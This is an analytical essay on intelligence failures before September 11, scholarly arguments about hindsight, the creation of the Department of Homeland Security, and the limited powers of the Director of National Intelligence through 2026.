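The political scientist Richard Betts was more pessimistic in his 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*. He argued that many sources of error are dilemmas that no reform can cure. One is the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In the hypothetical count, if analysts lowered their standards until they caught 99 percent of the real reports, they might also flag 10 percent of the rest. Only 1 in 100 of the roughly 1,009 flagged reports would then be real, and after a few weeks the analysts would stop taking the flags seriously. A good warning can also discredit the people who give it, because the prediction turns out to be false if the enemy calls off the attack after losing surprise.

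Betts thought that the major failures came mostly from leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less from analysts who miss the relevant data. He thought the usual remedies, including organisational consolidation, were either impractical, because leaders have too little time for them, or likely to create new problems while solving old ones.

It is easy to read too much into his title. Some failures are inevitable, but that does not mean any particular one was, just as the certainty of road deaths next year does not excuse a driver who runs a red light.

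Malcolm Gladwell's *New Yorker* essay *Connecting the Dots* (2003) applied these ideas to September 11. It opens with the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel after weeks of visible preparation. In hindsight, the clues look overwhelming. But Egypt had mobilised nineteen times that year without going to war, and the trusted source who telephoned on the last morning had been wrong in his two previous warnings. Calling up Israel's citizen army was also expensive and might itself have started a war.

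Gladwell thinks critics of the CIA and FBI repeat the mistake of working backward from a known outcome. Before al Qaeda bombed the US embassy in Nairobi in 1998, a man walked in and described a plot to blow it up, but he had failed a lie-detector test and told similar groundless stories at other embassies in Africa. Shelby's report mentions 68,000 counterterrorism leads, dating back to 1995, that the FBI had not assigned to anyone. Gladwell guesses that no more than a few hundred were useful, or well under 1 percent. He concludes that the surprise of September 11 exposed the limits of intelligence, and that the intelligence community was not to blame for those limits.

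He also warns that correcting for the last failure can cause the opposite one. The psychologist David Rosenhan sent sane volunteers to psychiatric hospitals, and the staff did not detect them. He then told another hospital to expect more impostors. Its staff confidently identified 41 of the next 193 patients as sane, though Rosenhan had sent nobody. The journalist Susannah Cahalan later raised serious doubts about Rosenhan's account of the first experiment, so the story is better as an illustration than as proof.

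Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, made this argument against the Commission itself in *The 9/11 Report: A Dissent*, his August 2004 review for the *New York Times*. He objected that the Commission had used hindsight to find missed opportunities, then leapt to the conclusion that the system was broken and that reorganising it would help. He thought the same history showed how hard it is for a government to act against something that has never happened before.

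Posner expanded the review into a book, *Preventing Surprise Attacks*. The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2005) reports in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* that Posner concluded there are strong limits to what anyone can do to prevent such attacks, and that the country had probably reached them. The Hoover Institution, which co-published the book, adds that he found the Commission's analysis superficial. He also opposed centralising control of intelligence, but a reader can accept his view of the failure without agreeing with him on that. His claim that the country had probably reached the limits is the hardest to believe, because some of the lapses would have taken little effort to avoid.

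Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, reviewed the 9/11 Commission's report in an essay. He praised its history but wrote that the Commission never explained how different policies could have prevented the attacks.

### Clues that needed no sifting

None of this accounts for the Mihdhar case. In January 2000 the CIA had already singled out Khalid al Mihdhar. It had his full name and knew he had a US visa, and it only needed to pass that information on.

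It is hard to blame hindsight for this judgement, because people saw at the time that the information mattered. Someone at the CIA drafted a report on the visa, but it never went out. "Mary", the FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, understood the cable about Hazmi's flight as soon as she read it, three weeks before the attacks. The agent on the Cole case wrote that August that someone would die. Fischhoff's students could not reconstruct what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, but investigators of the Mihdhar case had documents written by people who did not know it.

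Gladwell mentions Mihdhar and Hazmi only once, in a list of Shelby's complaints. This is a serious gap because his argument works best for vague or discredited warnings, and the warnings about these two men were neither.

Noise did play some part, since the FBI's representatives in the bin Laden Unit faced more cables than one person could read. The clues also identified two men but not what they were planning. If the CIA had passed the clues on, the FBI would have had two suspects to find, but it might or might not have uncovered the plot. Hindsight bias makes it easy to overestimate the chance that it would have.

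### Did the agencies fail to adapt?

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, blames years of inertia, which she calls an "adaptation failure". She argues that the intelligence agencies did not reorganise after the Cold War ended and the threat changed, even though several commissions and members of Congress recommended reforms. In her view, organisations naturally resist change, national-security officials have rational reasons to protect what they have, and the decentralised American system of government makes reform difficult.

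Joshua Rovner and Austin Long replied to Zegart in *International Security*, in an exchange titled *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Zegart, Rovner and Long, 2006). They found her model of bureaucratic inertia compelling, but objected that she assumed new threats require reorganisation and preferred centralisation whatever the international situation. They also disagreed with her about September 11, arguing that the agencies had given accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat and good tactical warning of the coming attacks, so the attacks were "a national failure" and not an intelligence failure.

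The Commission's evidence partly supports each side. In July 1995 a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment by the agencies, predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named Wall Street, the White House and civil aviation as vulnerable. An August 2001 briefing article for senior officials was titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". A week before the attacks, Clarke was still asking the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, whether al Qaeda was "a big deal", because nobody at the top had settled the question. This is the pattern Betts described, and it supports Rovner and Long's argument.

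The 1997 update of that estimate supports Zegart's view. It gave bin Laden three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda, although the agencies had by then learned that he led his own terrorist group. They produced no further national estimate on terrorism before the attacks. The Counterterrorist Center did not set up a strategic assessment branch until July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on September 10.

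Rovner and Long's claim about strategic warning is well supported, at least in general terms. Their claim about tactical warning is much weaker, because no warning that summer gave the date, place or method. Lerner also thinks the agencies did quite well, and he attributes their lapses to legal barriers, real or imagined, that Congress removed soon after the attacks. Those barriers explain the confusion over the August search, but no legal barrier kept the CIA from telling the FBI about a visa in January 2000.

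### Where the phrase fits

"Failure to connect the dots" describes the Moussaoui case well. The Minneapolis agents knew they lacked a link between him and a terrorist group, and Ahmed Ressam, already in custody, could have supplied it. The phrase also describes the CIA's failure to match Khalid Sheikh Mohammed with the nickname "Mukhtar", although in that case one agency held both pieces of information. It fits the wider picture of August 2001 less well. The Phoenix memo, Moussaoui's arrest, the search for Mihdhar and the summer's warnings were related, but they lay among thousands of unrelated reports, and this is where an inquiry is most likely to overestimate what anyone could have seen.

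"Failure to connect the dots" poorly describes the lapses that are hardest to excuse. The CIA did not have to combine any information to report Mihdhar's visa, or to have someone waiting when his group landed in Bangkok. The FBI already had both names when it gave the August search little priority. The phrase also leaves out the presidents and advisers who heard that al Qaeda was dangerous but did not decide how much that mattered.

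## Why did the criticism lead to the Department of Homeland Security?

The plan for a homeland security department came before the criticism. In February 2001, seven months before the attacks, a federal commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a single agency for work that more than 40 agencies then shared. In March, Representative Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, introduced a similar bill to combine the Customs Service, the Border Patrol, several offices that protected infrastructure, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disasters. Congress held hearings but did nothing more, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Brief Documentary History*.

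The Hart-Rudman plan concerned borders, emergencies and infrastructure. It left the CIA and the FBI as separate agencies, and so did the law that Congress passed in November 2002.

### A coordinator without a budget

President George W. Bush first tried to coordinate the existing agencies. On September 20, 2001, he told Congress he would create an Office of Homeland Security in the White House, and he established it by executive order on October 8. Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, ran it with a staff of about fifty. He was to write a national strategy and get federal, state and local agencies to follow it. A council of cabinet members would advise the president, as the National Security Council did on foreign threats.

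Ridge had the same weakness as the Director of Central Intelligence, since he did not control other agencies' budgets. When anthrax turned up in the mail that autumn, he had trouble getting the health agencies to work together. The Los Angeles Times' *A Mighty Tool to Wage War* (2002) reported that agencies responded to him slowly, if at all. Richard Clarke thought such an office could work if the president backed it, because his own staff had managed something similar under President Clinton. But Ridge complained that he had to clear everything with the White House chief of staff.

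Three days after the executive order, Senators Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, and Arlen Specter, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a full department. It followed the Hart-Rudman plan and included the Coast Guard. The administration opposed it for months. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002) of March 19, the president's press secretary said that more than a dozen agencies did some homeland security work and that he knew of no bill that would move all of them. He argued that the president would therefore need a coordinator whatever Congress did, and that "creating a Cabinet post doesn't solve anything".

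By then the quarrel was also about who would supervise Ridge. He briefed members of Congress in private but would not testify, on the ground that presidential advisers traditionally do not. Senators from both parties wrote to ask for a meeting with the president, and reporters at Fleischer's briefing asked about subpoenas. A Wilson Center study quotes the budget director, Mitch Daniels, who feared a war on terrorism run "by a committee of 535 people", meaning Congress. Members of Congress had an interest in creating Ridge's job by law, because the Senate would then confirm him and both houses would control his budget.

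### The reversal of June 2002

Lieberman's committee approved his bill in late May. The White House had pressed Republicans to fight it, according to Time's *Inside Bush's Big Plan*, but within about two weeks Ridge phoned Lieberman. On June 6 Bush proposed his own department. According to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Welcomes Ridge To Hearing On Homeland Security Department* (2002), his plan "tracks closely" to the senator's, though it included more agencies. Bush also dropped his objection to Ridge testifying. In remarks printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2002), he said he would direct Ridge to make the case to Congress, where he expected "a lot of turf protection".

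At the first House hearing on the plan, Lieberman said he did not accept that another such attack was inevitable if the country organised itself to prevent one. Diane Watson, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wanted a long study first. PBS reported her view that the existing agencies' budgets would not cover the cost and that "throwing them all under one head is not going to solve our problem".

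The House passed the bill 295 to 132 on July 26, and the Senate passed an amended version 90 to 9 on November 19. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25. The department opened on January 24, 2003, and most of the agencies joined it on March 1.

### Which agencies moved

The official count is 22, and the Department of Homeland Security's *History* lists them with their former homes. Sorted by the kind of work they did, they look like this:

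| Work | Agencies and former homes |
|---|---|
| Borders and transport | Customs Service (Treasury); Immigration and Naturalization Service (Justice); Transportation Security Administration (Transportation); Coast Guard (Transportation); part of the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (Agriculture) |
| Protection and police training | Secret Service (Treasury); Federal Protective Service (General Services Administration); Federal Law Enforcement Training Center (Treasury) |
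| Emergencies | FEMA (independent); Strategic National Stockpile and National Disaster Medical System (Health and Human Services); Nuclear Incident Response Team (Energy); Domestic Emergency Support Teams (Justice); Office for Domestic Preparedness (Justice); National Domestic Preparedness Office (FBI) |
| Research on weapons and disease | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear countermeasures programs (Energy); Environmental Measurements Laboratory (Energy); National BW (biological warfare) Defense Analysis Center (Defense); Plum Island Animal Disease Center (Agriculture) |
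| Computers, communications and infrastructure | Federal Computer Incident Response Center (General Services Administration); National Communications System (Defense); National Infrastructure Protection Center (FBI); Energy Security and Assurance Program (Energy) |

The reorganisation also split agencies up. INS inspectors and the Border Patrol joined Customs inspectors in what became Customs and Border Protection (CBP), INS investigators joined Customs investigators in Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and a third agency handled applications for visas and citizenship. The medical stockpile and the disaster medical system moved to the new department but went back to the health department in July 2004.

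### Why the FBI and CIA stayed out

The ten missed opportunities on the 9/11 Commission's list all belong to the CIA, the FBI or both, and none to these 22 agencies. The agencies that moved did rather well, since customs officers caught Ahmed Ressam, and the INS arrested Zacarias Moussaoui and told the FBI that Khalid al Mihdhar was in the country. PBS (2002) pointed out on the day of Bush's speech that the two agencies criticized over the attacks would remain independent. Only a few parts of the FBI moved, chiefly the two offices in the table.

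Timing probably explains much of this. When Bush made his proposal, the Joint Inquiry had not yet published its account of the hijackers, and the Commission did not exist. The Hart-Rudman plan already had a draft bill, but no comparable plan existed for the CIA and FBI. Merging those two agencies would also have put foreign spying and domestic policing under one command, which Congress had set out to prevent in 1947.

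The Act did respond to the complaint that agencies had failed to put their information together. One of the new department's divisions was to review intelligence and police information from the whole government and produce a single daily picture of threats. But the law left terrorism investigations with the FBI and gave the department only an analytical and advisory role, so the division depended on other agencies for much of its information. It also had trouble finding staff. More than fifteen people declined requests to apply for its top post, and of the 795 people the administration announced would transfer from the FBI's cybersecurity office, only 22 did.

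The secretary of homeland security could not give orders to the CIA or the FBI, so the law did not supply the case manager whose absence the Commission later criticised. Congress took up that problem only in the intelligence law of 2004. *Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2014) describes a general mistake in which reformers complain of overlap or poor coordination and then centralise authority, which may cure neither. Its main example is President Obama's 2012 plan to combine six trade and business agencies, which the White House justified by citing duplication and poor coordination. The proposed department would have had four divisions whose duties still seemed to overlap.

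Critics complained about coordination between the CIA and the FBI, and Congress responded by centralising other agencies. But the attacks had also exposed other problems. Nineteen hijackers had entered the country through its border posts and boarded aircraft through its checkpoints, and the government needed to be better at handling the aftermath of an attack. A department of borders, transport and emergencies was a reasonable answer to those problems. Frank Hoffman, who had worked for the Hart-Rudman commission, told Government Executive (2002) that the plan "matches accountability and authority". That was true of the border, but nobody had gained similar authority over intelligence.

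### Why a failure produced a merger

The simplest explanation is that the public wanted to see the government do something. Congress had ignored Thornberry's bill before the attacks, and afterwards the Senate passed a larger version by ten to one. But the attacks alone were not enough, since Lieberman's bill made little headway for more than seven months. The Los Angeles Times called Bush's change of mind a tacit admission that Ridge's small office was not working. The office had been tried as the alternative to a department for eight months, and it was hard to point to anything it had done.

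Party politics was another motive. Clarke thought the White House saw two disasters coming, an unmanageable department and a law that carried the name of Lieberman, the Democratic candidate for vice president in 2000. By sending Congress its own bill, the White House could at least keep his name off the law.

None of this explains why Bush proposed a bigger department than anyone else did. In *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast accept that Bush did not want to be on the losing side, but argue that he also wanted to weaken domestic regulation. Moving an agency into a new department gives it urgent security work but no new money. The agency then has to neglect duties set by older laws, such as protecting fisheries, so the president can shrink a program that Congress never voted to cut.

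The three scholars rely on the record of how the law was made. The administration pressed for the largest possible department, although some of its own aides warned of the security risks. Legislators and staff understood at the time that the agencies' older duties would suffer. The White House also promised that the merger would cost nothing extra and was willing to consider adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. The scholars think these last two choices make little sense unless the White House wanted to affect the older duties.

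That last step is weaker than they suggest. Reactors and airliners are obvious terrorist targets, so a planner who cared only about security might have considered both agencies. A president who had argued against a new department also had an ordinary reason to promise that it would be cheap. Cohen and her co-authors leave open how far anyone consciously schemed. They do establish that the White House knew the plan would hurt other work and went ahead.

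There is better evidence that Bush pursued other aims on employment rules, because he did so openly. He demanded that employees who moved to the department lose their civil service protections, and argued that homeland defence was too unpredictable for the usual union restrictions. Unions fought the resulting rules, which a federal judge had twice found invalid by October 2005.

The merger may also have been mostly for show. In *Internal Governance of Agencies*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter distinguishes three reasons for reorganising. A "sieve" is meant to separate signal from noise, a "shove" pushes an agency toward its leader's policies, and a "show" reassures an audience. Carpenter writes mainly about changes inside agencies, but he also cites research on wider reorganisations, including a 1983 article in which James March and Johan Olsen argued that most comprehensive reorganisations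 are ceremonial.

The creation of the Department of Homeland Security had some of each. The daily threat picture was meant as a sieve, and *Crisis Bureaucracy* describes a shove. But the show theory has trouble explaining why legislators, officials and interest groups fought so hard over the department's structure. As Cohen and her co-authors point out, they would hardly have done so if the structure made no difference. Even if the department began as a gesture, it could still change the work of its 180,000 employees.

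### Displaced missions

The sociologist Charles Perrow (2006) made the best-known case against the merger in *The Disaster after 9/11*, arguing that the government should have kept the agencies separate and coordinated them from the White House. In his view, large and varied organisations cannot run on central orders and instead need a clear purpose from the top, shared information, and frequent joint exercises in which people from different agencies get to know each other. During the anthrax attacks, for example, an official at the Centers for Disease Control reached the right people at the FBI because she had happened to befriend an agent at an unrelated conference.

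Perrow's main evidence that security work displaced other missions comes from the Coast Guard. In Pittsburgh, where it controls traffic on the Ohio River, security grew from 10 percent of its activity to 50 percent. If its total activity stayed the same, its other work fell by more than two-fifths. Nationally, its drug interdiction effort fell by 60 percent after September 11, and its work on fishing rules and territories by 38 percent. Cuellar, who co-wrote *Crisis Bureaucracy*, notes that a bipartisan group of legislators had foreseen that its environmental and safety work would suffer and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

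These figures show displacement, but not that the merger caused it. They measure the change since the attacks, and the Coast Guard would have taken on more security work in any department. The merger may have made the change last longer or go further.

In 2002 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, predicted that FEMA would get worse at handling natural disasters inside a department focused on terrorism. Richard Armey, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the bill creating the department, rewrote it to keep FEMA mainly a disaster agency, over White House objections. When Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck in 2005, the response was unprepared and disjointed. Perrow thinks it plausible that much of the failure came from a combination of FEMA's absorption into the department, the emphasis on terrorism and the administration's neglect of natural disasters.

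The Brookings forecast makes this more persuasive than most explanations after the event, because it predates Katrina. Still, Perrow's own history of FEMA includes a counterexample. The agency was independent under President Reagan, yet it neglected natural disasters in favour of nuclear attack and domestic radicals. Inexperienced political appointees also ran FEMA in 2005, and they could have run a separate agency just as badly. The merger probably contributed, but how much is uncertain.

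Derthick (2009), in *The Transformation That Fell Short*, studied the two hurricanes and concluded that traditional federalism had prevailed over the administration's attempt to nationalise emergency management. But *The Political Economy of FEMA*, a Mercatus Center paper, found one apparent improvement between the merger and Katrina. Disaster spending was no longer higher in states with members on FEMA's oversight committees, although states that mattered politically to the president still received more disaster declarations.

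### Management and oversight

Bush gave the department four months to open. It began in the basement of a Navy building, and some offices went for weeks without telephones. It had to connect 650 separate computer systems. Officials advertised a budget of $40 billion, but about a third went to other bodies such as the Pentagon. Five of the agencies had brought $19 billion of the remaining $27 billion with them, which left about $8 billion for the other seventeen and for anything new.

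Within a year of the Act, the GAO had put the department on its "high risk" list, which signals serious performance problems. Several of its agencies had been on the list before they joined the department. The White House budget office later examined 33 homeland security programs and rated four of them effective. The head of the GAO had warned that private-sector mergers take five to seven years to work and that public-sector ones are harder, so a poor rating in the first year is weak evidence of whether the merger worked.

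Later assessments were also critical. Five years on, the IBM Center for the Business of Government's *Strengthening Homeland Security* found that the effort was "anything but unified" and that the main older agencies still generally set their own agendas. The Partnership for Public Service (2011), a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, listed the department's early problems with purchasing, financial controls, information technology and contractors, and wrote that they "remain today". John Magaw, the first head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), called the whole thing "a walking nightmare from the very beginning" in a magazine article that Bunk republished.

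Congress merged the agencies but kept its own committees separate. In December 2000 the Gilmore Commission, a federal panel on terrorism, had counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the subject. It wanted one powerful committee in each house, but the chairs who would have lost authority did not agree. Ridge said that he and his top assistants testified 160 times in the first year, about three times a week, and that his staff gave more than 1,300 briefings.

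Perrow thinks this drawback is partly worth accepting, because a small committee with a narrow subject may expose failures that a larger one would let pass. The harm is clearest in the grants to states. A formula in the 2001 PATRIOT Act divided 40 percent of the money equally among the states, and the administration distributed the rest by population. Wyoming received $61 a person, New York $25 and California $14. In December 2004 the department found a way to avoid the formula when making grants to cities, and New York City's grant rose from $47 million to $208 million. This is a small point in the department's favour, since it took on powerful senators to do it.

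### What defenders can claim

Federal News Network's *Transforming homeland security* reports that people who think the department has worked point to the absence of another attack on American soil. This is weak evidence because attacks on the scale of September 11 were almost unknown before the department existed, so a decade without one would have been likely anyway. Other things also changed, including the start of the war in Afghanistan and the end of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations.

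The better defence of the merger is that it combined border inspection. Before 2003, a traveller or shipment arriving at a port might face officers from Treasury, Justice and Agriculture, and the creation of CBP put them in one organisation. These officers worked in the same place and inspected the same arrivals, so the case for merging them is much stronger than the case for including an animal disease laboratory. Customs and immigration investigators had less obviously in common.

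Perrow accepts that border security, airline security and immigration checks improved, but says the government could have made these improvements without reorganising. He is largely right about aviation, because Congress created the TSA in November 2001 and it was already taking over airport screening when it moved into the Department of Homeland Security. His claim is harder to judge for the border. Separate inspectorates could have shared lists and procedures, but the White House had spent eight months trying to get separate agencies to cooperate, with little success.

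### The department in 2026

The department grew from about 180,000 employees at its start to 216,000 by its fifth anniversary, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Department Celebrates Five Years* (2008). PolicyRisk's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an unsigned reference page, reports that it now has roughly 240,000 employees and a budget of more than $100 billion, which makes it the third-largest cabinet department. The page describes a "deliberately heterogeneous collection" of agencies and lists border control, immigration enforcement and immigration benefits first among their missions.

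Totals like these cannot show whether immigration enforcement has displaced counterterrorism. That would take a count of hours by task, like the figures that revealed the Coast Guard's shift after 2001. The mechanism described in *Crisis Bureaucracy* could cause such a shift, with immigration as the urgent new work that displaces the older duty of counterterrorism. Consolidation makes the shift easier to order, because a secretary in charge of both can reassign investigators without asking another department.

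## How much power did the Director of National Intelligence get, and what became of it?

Even after Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, nobody was in charge of a case that involved both the CIA and the FBI. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission proposed a National Intelligence Director, who would manage all the intelligence agencies, and a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC). Congress created both that December in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, but it changed the director's title to Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and gave the position much less power than the Commission had wanted. By the summer of 2026 the DNI's staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), had shrunk to little more than half its size eighteen months earlier.

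### What the Commission asked for

The Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) was responsible for the whole intelligence community but did not control its money, senior appointments or common standards. The Commission wanted the new director to control all three. Congress would pass one intelligence appropriation and pay it to the director, who would divide it among the agencies and could move money when priorities changed. The director would approve candidates to lead the CIA, the NSA, the FBI's intelligence office and several other agencies before the president considered them, and would set training, security and data rules for every agency.

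The Commission wanted a small office of "several hundred people" in the Executive Office of the President, who would replace the CIA staff already managing the intelligence community. It modeled the office on a large company whose chief executive controls the budget and the division heads but needs only a modest headquarters.

The new director would not run the CIA. The Commission admitted that a director without an agency might have a weaker base of support, but thought the split was worth it. The director would have to oversee intelligence collection inside the United States, and there were reasons in law and custom not to give that job to the head of the CIA. The split would also end the DCI's conflict of interest over money.

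The NCTC was the bolder idea. In 2004 the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and a joint center at CIA headquarters all analysed terrorism, and there were too few experts to staff them all. The joint center had the lead, but its rules barred it from operations. The Commission wanted to build the NCTC on that center. Analysts on loan from many agencies would pool everything the government knew about Islamist terrorism, and planners in the same organisation would use that information to assign tasks.

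It illustrated the idea with a hypothetical case that closely follows the real one from January 2000. The NSA learns that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur, and NSA specialists on the NCTC's staff help identify him. The center then asks the CIA to follow him abroad, Homeland Security to watch the borders and the FBI to prepare at home, and it revises the plan as the case develops. In the real case, nobody had the job of asking the NSA for Nawaf al Hazmi's surname or making sure someone was waiting at Bangkok airport.

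The agencies would still carry out the operations, and an agency head who disliked an assignment could appeal to the National Security Council and the president. But the head of the NCTC would need some leverage, so the Commission wanted this official to have a veto over who became counterterrorism chief at the CIA, the FBI and the State Department, and over who led two military commands.

The Commission said the most serious disadvantage of such a center was "the reverse of its greatest virtue", the danger that it might "concentrate too much power in one place". As safeguards, it proposed having a law or executive order define how far the center could direct other agencies, and leaving policy to the National Security Council.

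### The military model

The Commission took much of this design from the armed forces. Before the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines guarded their independence even when they fought together, and critics blamed this for the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. The act separated preparing forces from using them. Each service recruits, trains and equips its own people, then assigns them to a joint commander, such as the head of Central Command, who leads everyone in the operation. Officers must serve outside their own service to reach senior rank.

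Under the Commission's plan, the CIA, the NSA and the other agencies would play the role of the military services, hiring and training specialists. National centers on terrorism, weapons proliferation or China would play the role of the joint commands.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because the four services already belonged to one department, under a secretary who controlled their budgets. Congress could make them work jointly without taking them away from anyone. The intelligence agencies, apart from the CIA, belonged to six different departments, so Congress would have had to take power from six cabinet members to give the National Intelligence Director the standing of a defense secretary. The Commission knew this, and compared parts of the government to separate stoves, many of them legally entitled to "cast-iron pipes of their own".

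### What Congress granted

The Commission published its report during the 2004 presidential campaign. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, quickly endorsed all of its recommendations. President Bush soon backed a national intelligence director but did not want the office in the White House. The Act passed the House by 336 to 75 and the Senate by 89 to 2, and Bush signed it on December 17.

| | What the Commission proposed | What the Act of 2004 granted |
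|---|---|---|
| Money | One appropriation, paid to the director, who could move funds among the national agencies | The director decides what goes into the budget request, but most of the money still goes through the departments. Without a department's consent, the director can move less than $150 million a year out of it, and less than 5 percent of its intelligence funds |
| Agency heads | The director approves candidates and submits them to the president | The director recommends the head of the CIA and must agree to a department's candidate for the NSA and some other agencies, but cannot fire them |
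| Standards | Common rules on staff, security and data | Largely granted |
| Location | Executive Office of the President | Outside the Executive Office |
| NCTC | In the Executive Office, with pooled analysis and joint planning, and a veto over other agencies' counterterrorism chiefs | Part of the DNI's office, with pooled analysis and joint planning, but no veto |
| Departments' authority | Agencies give up some of it | Section 1018 protects it |

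The DNI gained some powers that the old DCI lacked. A defense secretary who wants to appoint a new head of the NSA now needs the DNI's agreement, and if the DNI refuses, the secretary can only take the matter to the president. The DNI also determines the budget request, which the DCI had only helped to assemble. But once Congress has approved the money, the DNI has little leverage to make an agency change course.

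The Act also made the head of the NCTC report to the DNI on intelligence and to the president on planning, partly because the Commission had wanted the center to plan for the whole government and not only for the intelligence agencies.

### Section 1018 and the Pentagon

Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had asked the Commission whether agencies should "give up some of their existing turf and authority" for joint work. But when Congress wrote the bill, the Pentagon and its allies fought to keep the Pentagon's authority. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Duncan Hunter, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, that money for the NSA and the satellite agencies should keep going through the defense secretary. Hunter feared that a director outside the Pentagon could take satellites away from soldiers who needed them. In November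 2004 House leaders withdrew the bill, partly because of his objections.

This was partly a turf war, but military operations were also at stake. The Commission itself noted that the 1991 Gulf War had shown how much precision warfare depends on national satellites, and in late 2004 American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Section 1018 settled Hunter's objection by requiring the president to issue guidelines so that the DNI would use the new powers in a manner that "respects and does not abrogate" department heads' legal responsibilities. The vague phrase suited the departments, since a secretary who disliked an instruction could claim that it abrogated those responsibilities.

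Bush dealt with the ambiguity in July 2008 by revising Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that sets out which agency does what. The revised order named the DNI as head of the intelligence community and told agencies to carry out the DNI's directives. A department head who thought a directive broke section 1018 could take the matter to the DNI, the National Security Council or the president. This improved the DNI's position, because it was now up to the department head to object. But the order also protected the responsibilities of the CIA's director, whom section 1018 had not mentioned. The DNI might have hoped to direct the CIA, since it was the one large agency that belonged to no department.

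### Blair against Panetta

In May 2009 the DNI, Dennis Blair, issued a directive claiming the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country. The CIA's station chief had always filled that role. Blair expected that to continue almost everywhere, but thought an officer from another agency might suit a few places, such as those where the NSA did most of the intelligence work. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told his staff to disregard the directive. In November the White House sided with Panetta. Blair left office in May 2010.

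Panetta formally reported to Blair but had better political connections, and his officers did the work that presidents cared about most. The CIA also handles many of its relationships with foreign spy services through its stations, so it had a practical reason to resist as well as a territorial one.

The dispute was one of several. ODNI officials also removed CIA representatives from some interagency committees to take the intelligence seat themselves, even where the CIA was still heavily involved in the subject. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, gives this example in *Unintelligent Design*, an essay he wrote for The National Interest soon after Blair's departure.

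### How large the office grew

In WYSO's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, a 2026 report by NPR, Steven Cash, a former CIA and Senate committee officer, recalls a joke that the new director was supposed to get only a deputy, a conference table with 18 chairs and a very good coffee machine. The exact size of the office's staff is classified, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) put it at about 2,000 people by January 2025, and Peterson's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* (2025) put it at nearly 1,850.

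Critics' comparison of these figures with the Commission's "several hundred" is not quite fair, because the several hundred were to manage the community, and the Commission described the NCTC separately. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the NCTC alone had more than 1,000 people at its peak. If it still accounted for around half the total in 2025, the rest of the office was perhaps two or three times the size the Commission had in mind, which is much less growth than the critics' comparison implies.

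Much of the ODNI staff consisted of officers on loan from the CIA and other agencies. In *Floor Speech on ODNI Reform* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, recalls a briefing at which an ODNI aide described a new "fusion cell" against the Islamic State. He says Dan Coats, a senator who later became DNI, worried that the office would soon need a fusion cell for its fusion cells.

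### Pillar's case against the office

Pillar called the DNI's job "a lemon". He pointed out that the proposal had been around for years before September 11, so it could hardly have come from the Commission's findings about the plot. The Department of Homeland Security had also been proposed before the attacks. He thought the public wanted reassurance, and creating a new office was a ready way to provide it.

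He also thought the Commission had misread its own evidence. He argued that officials cooperate because they know each other and share a goal, not because of their positions on an organisation chart. The CIA already had procedures for putting Khalid al Mihdhar on a watchlist, but its officers either did not follow them or had too much else to read.

Pillar's most interesting argument is that the reform split up the system. The CIA was the only agency that served no single department, and its director had also led the whole community. Congress separated the two jobs, which left the CIA without its wider role and the DNI without an agency. If the DNI really runs the community, the job is as big as the one that critics had called too big for the DCI. If not, Pillar asked what the reorganisation had accomplished.

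He did not think more legal power would solve this, because departments will insist on controlling their own intelligence agencies under any arrangement. The State Department's analysts exist to serve the secretary of state, and the agency that produces intelligence maps also makes the military's maps. A DNI will therefore always be more of a "supplicant" than a commander. Cutting the DNI's staff would not help either, because they were the only people a DNI could count on, and without them the DNI would depend even more on other agencies' goodwill.

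In 2010 Pillar advised leaving the new structure alone. Every reorganisation takes time while people learn whom to call and whom to trust, and he doubted that another one would be worth that time. He expected a future intelligence failure to force one anyway.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the office usually point to work the public never sees. In *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), Mike Casey, who ran the ODNI's counterintelligence center, says the office does "unsexy, important things". For example, it sets security standards for classified rooms so that people from different agencies can work in the same building. It also has special authority to combine foreign and domestic intelligence, which was the Commission's main reason for not giving the job to the CIA. Cash thinks the agencies made important but imperfect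 advances in sharing information over twenty-five years.

In 2007 the office introduced a program modelled on Goldwater-Nichols, under which civilian intelligence officers had to work outside their home agency to reach senior ranks. If cooperation depends on informal contacts between agencies, as Pillar argued, this requirement is a sensible way to build them. Pillar granted that the ODNI had done some good with compatible computer systems, and probably with common training and security standards.

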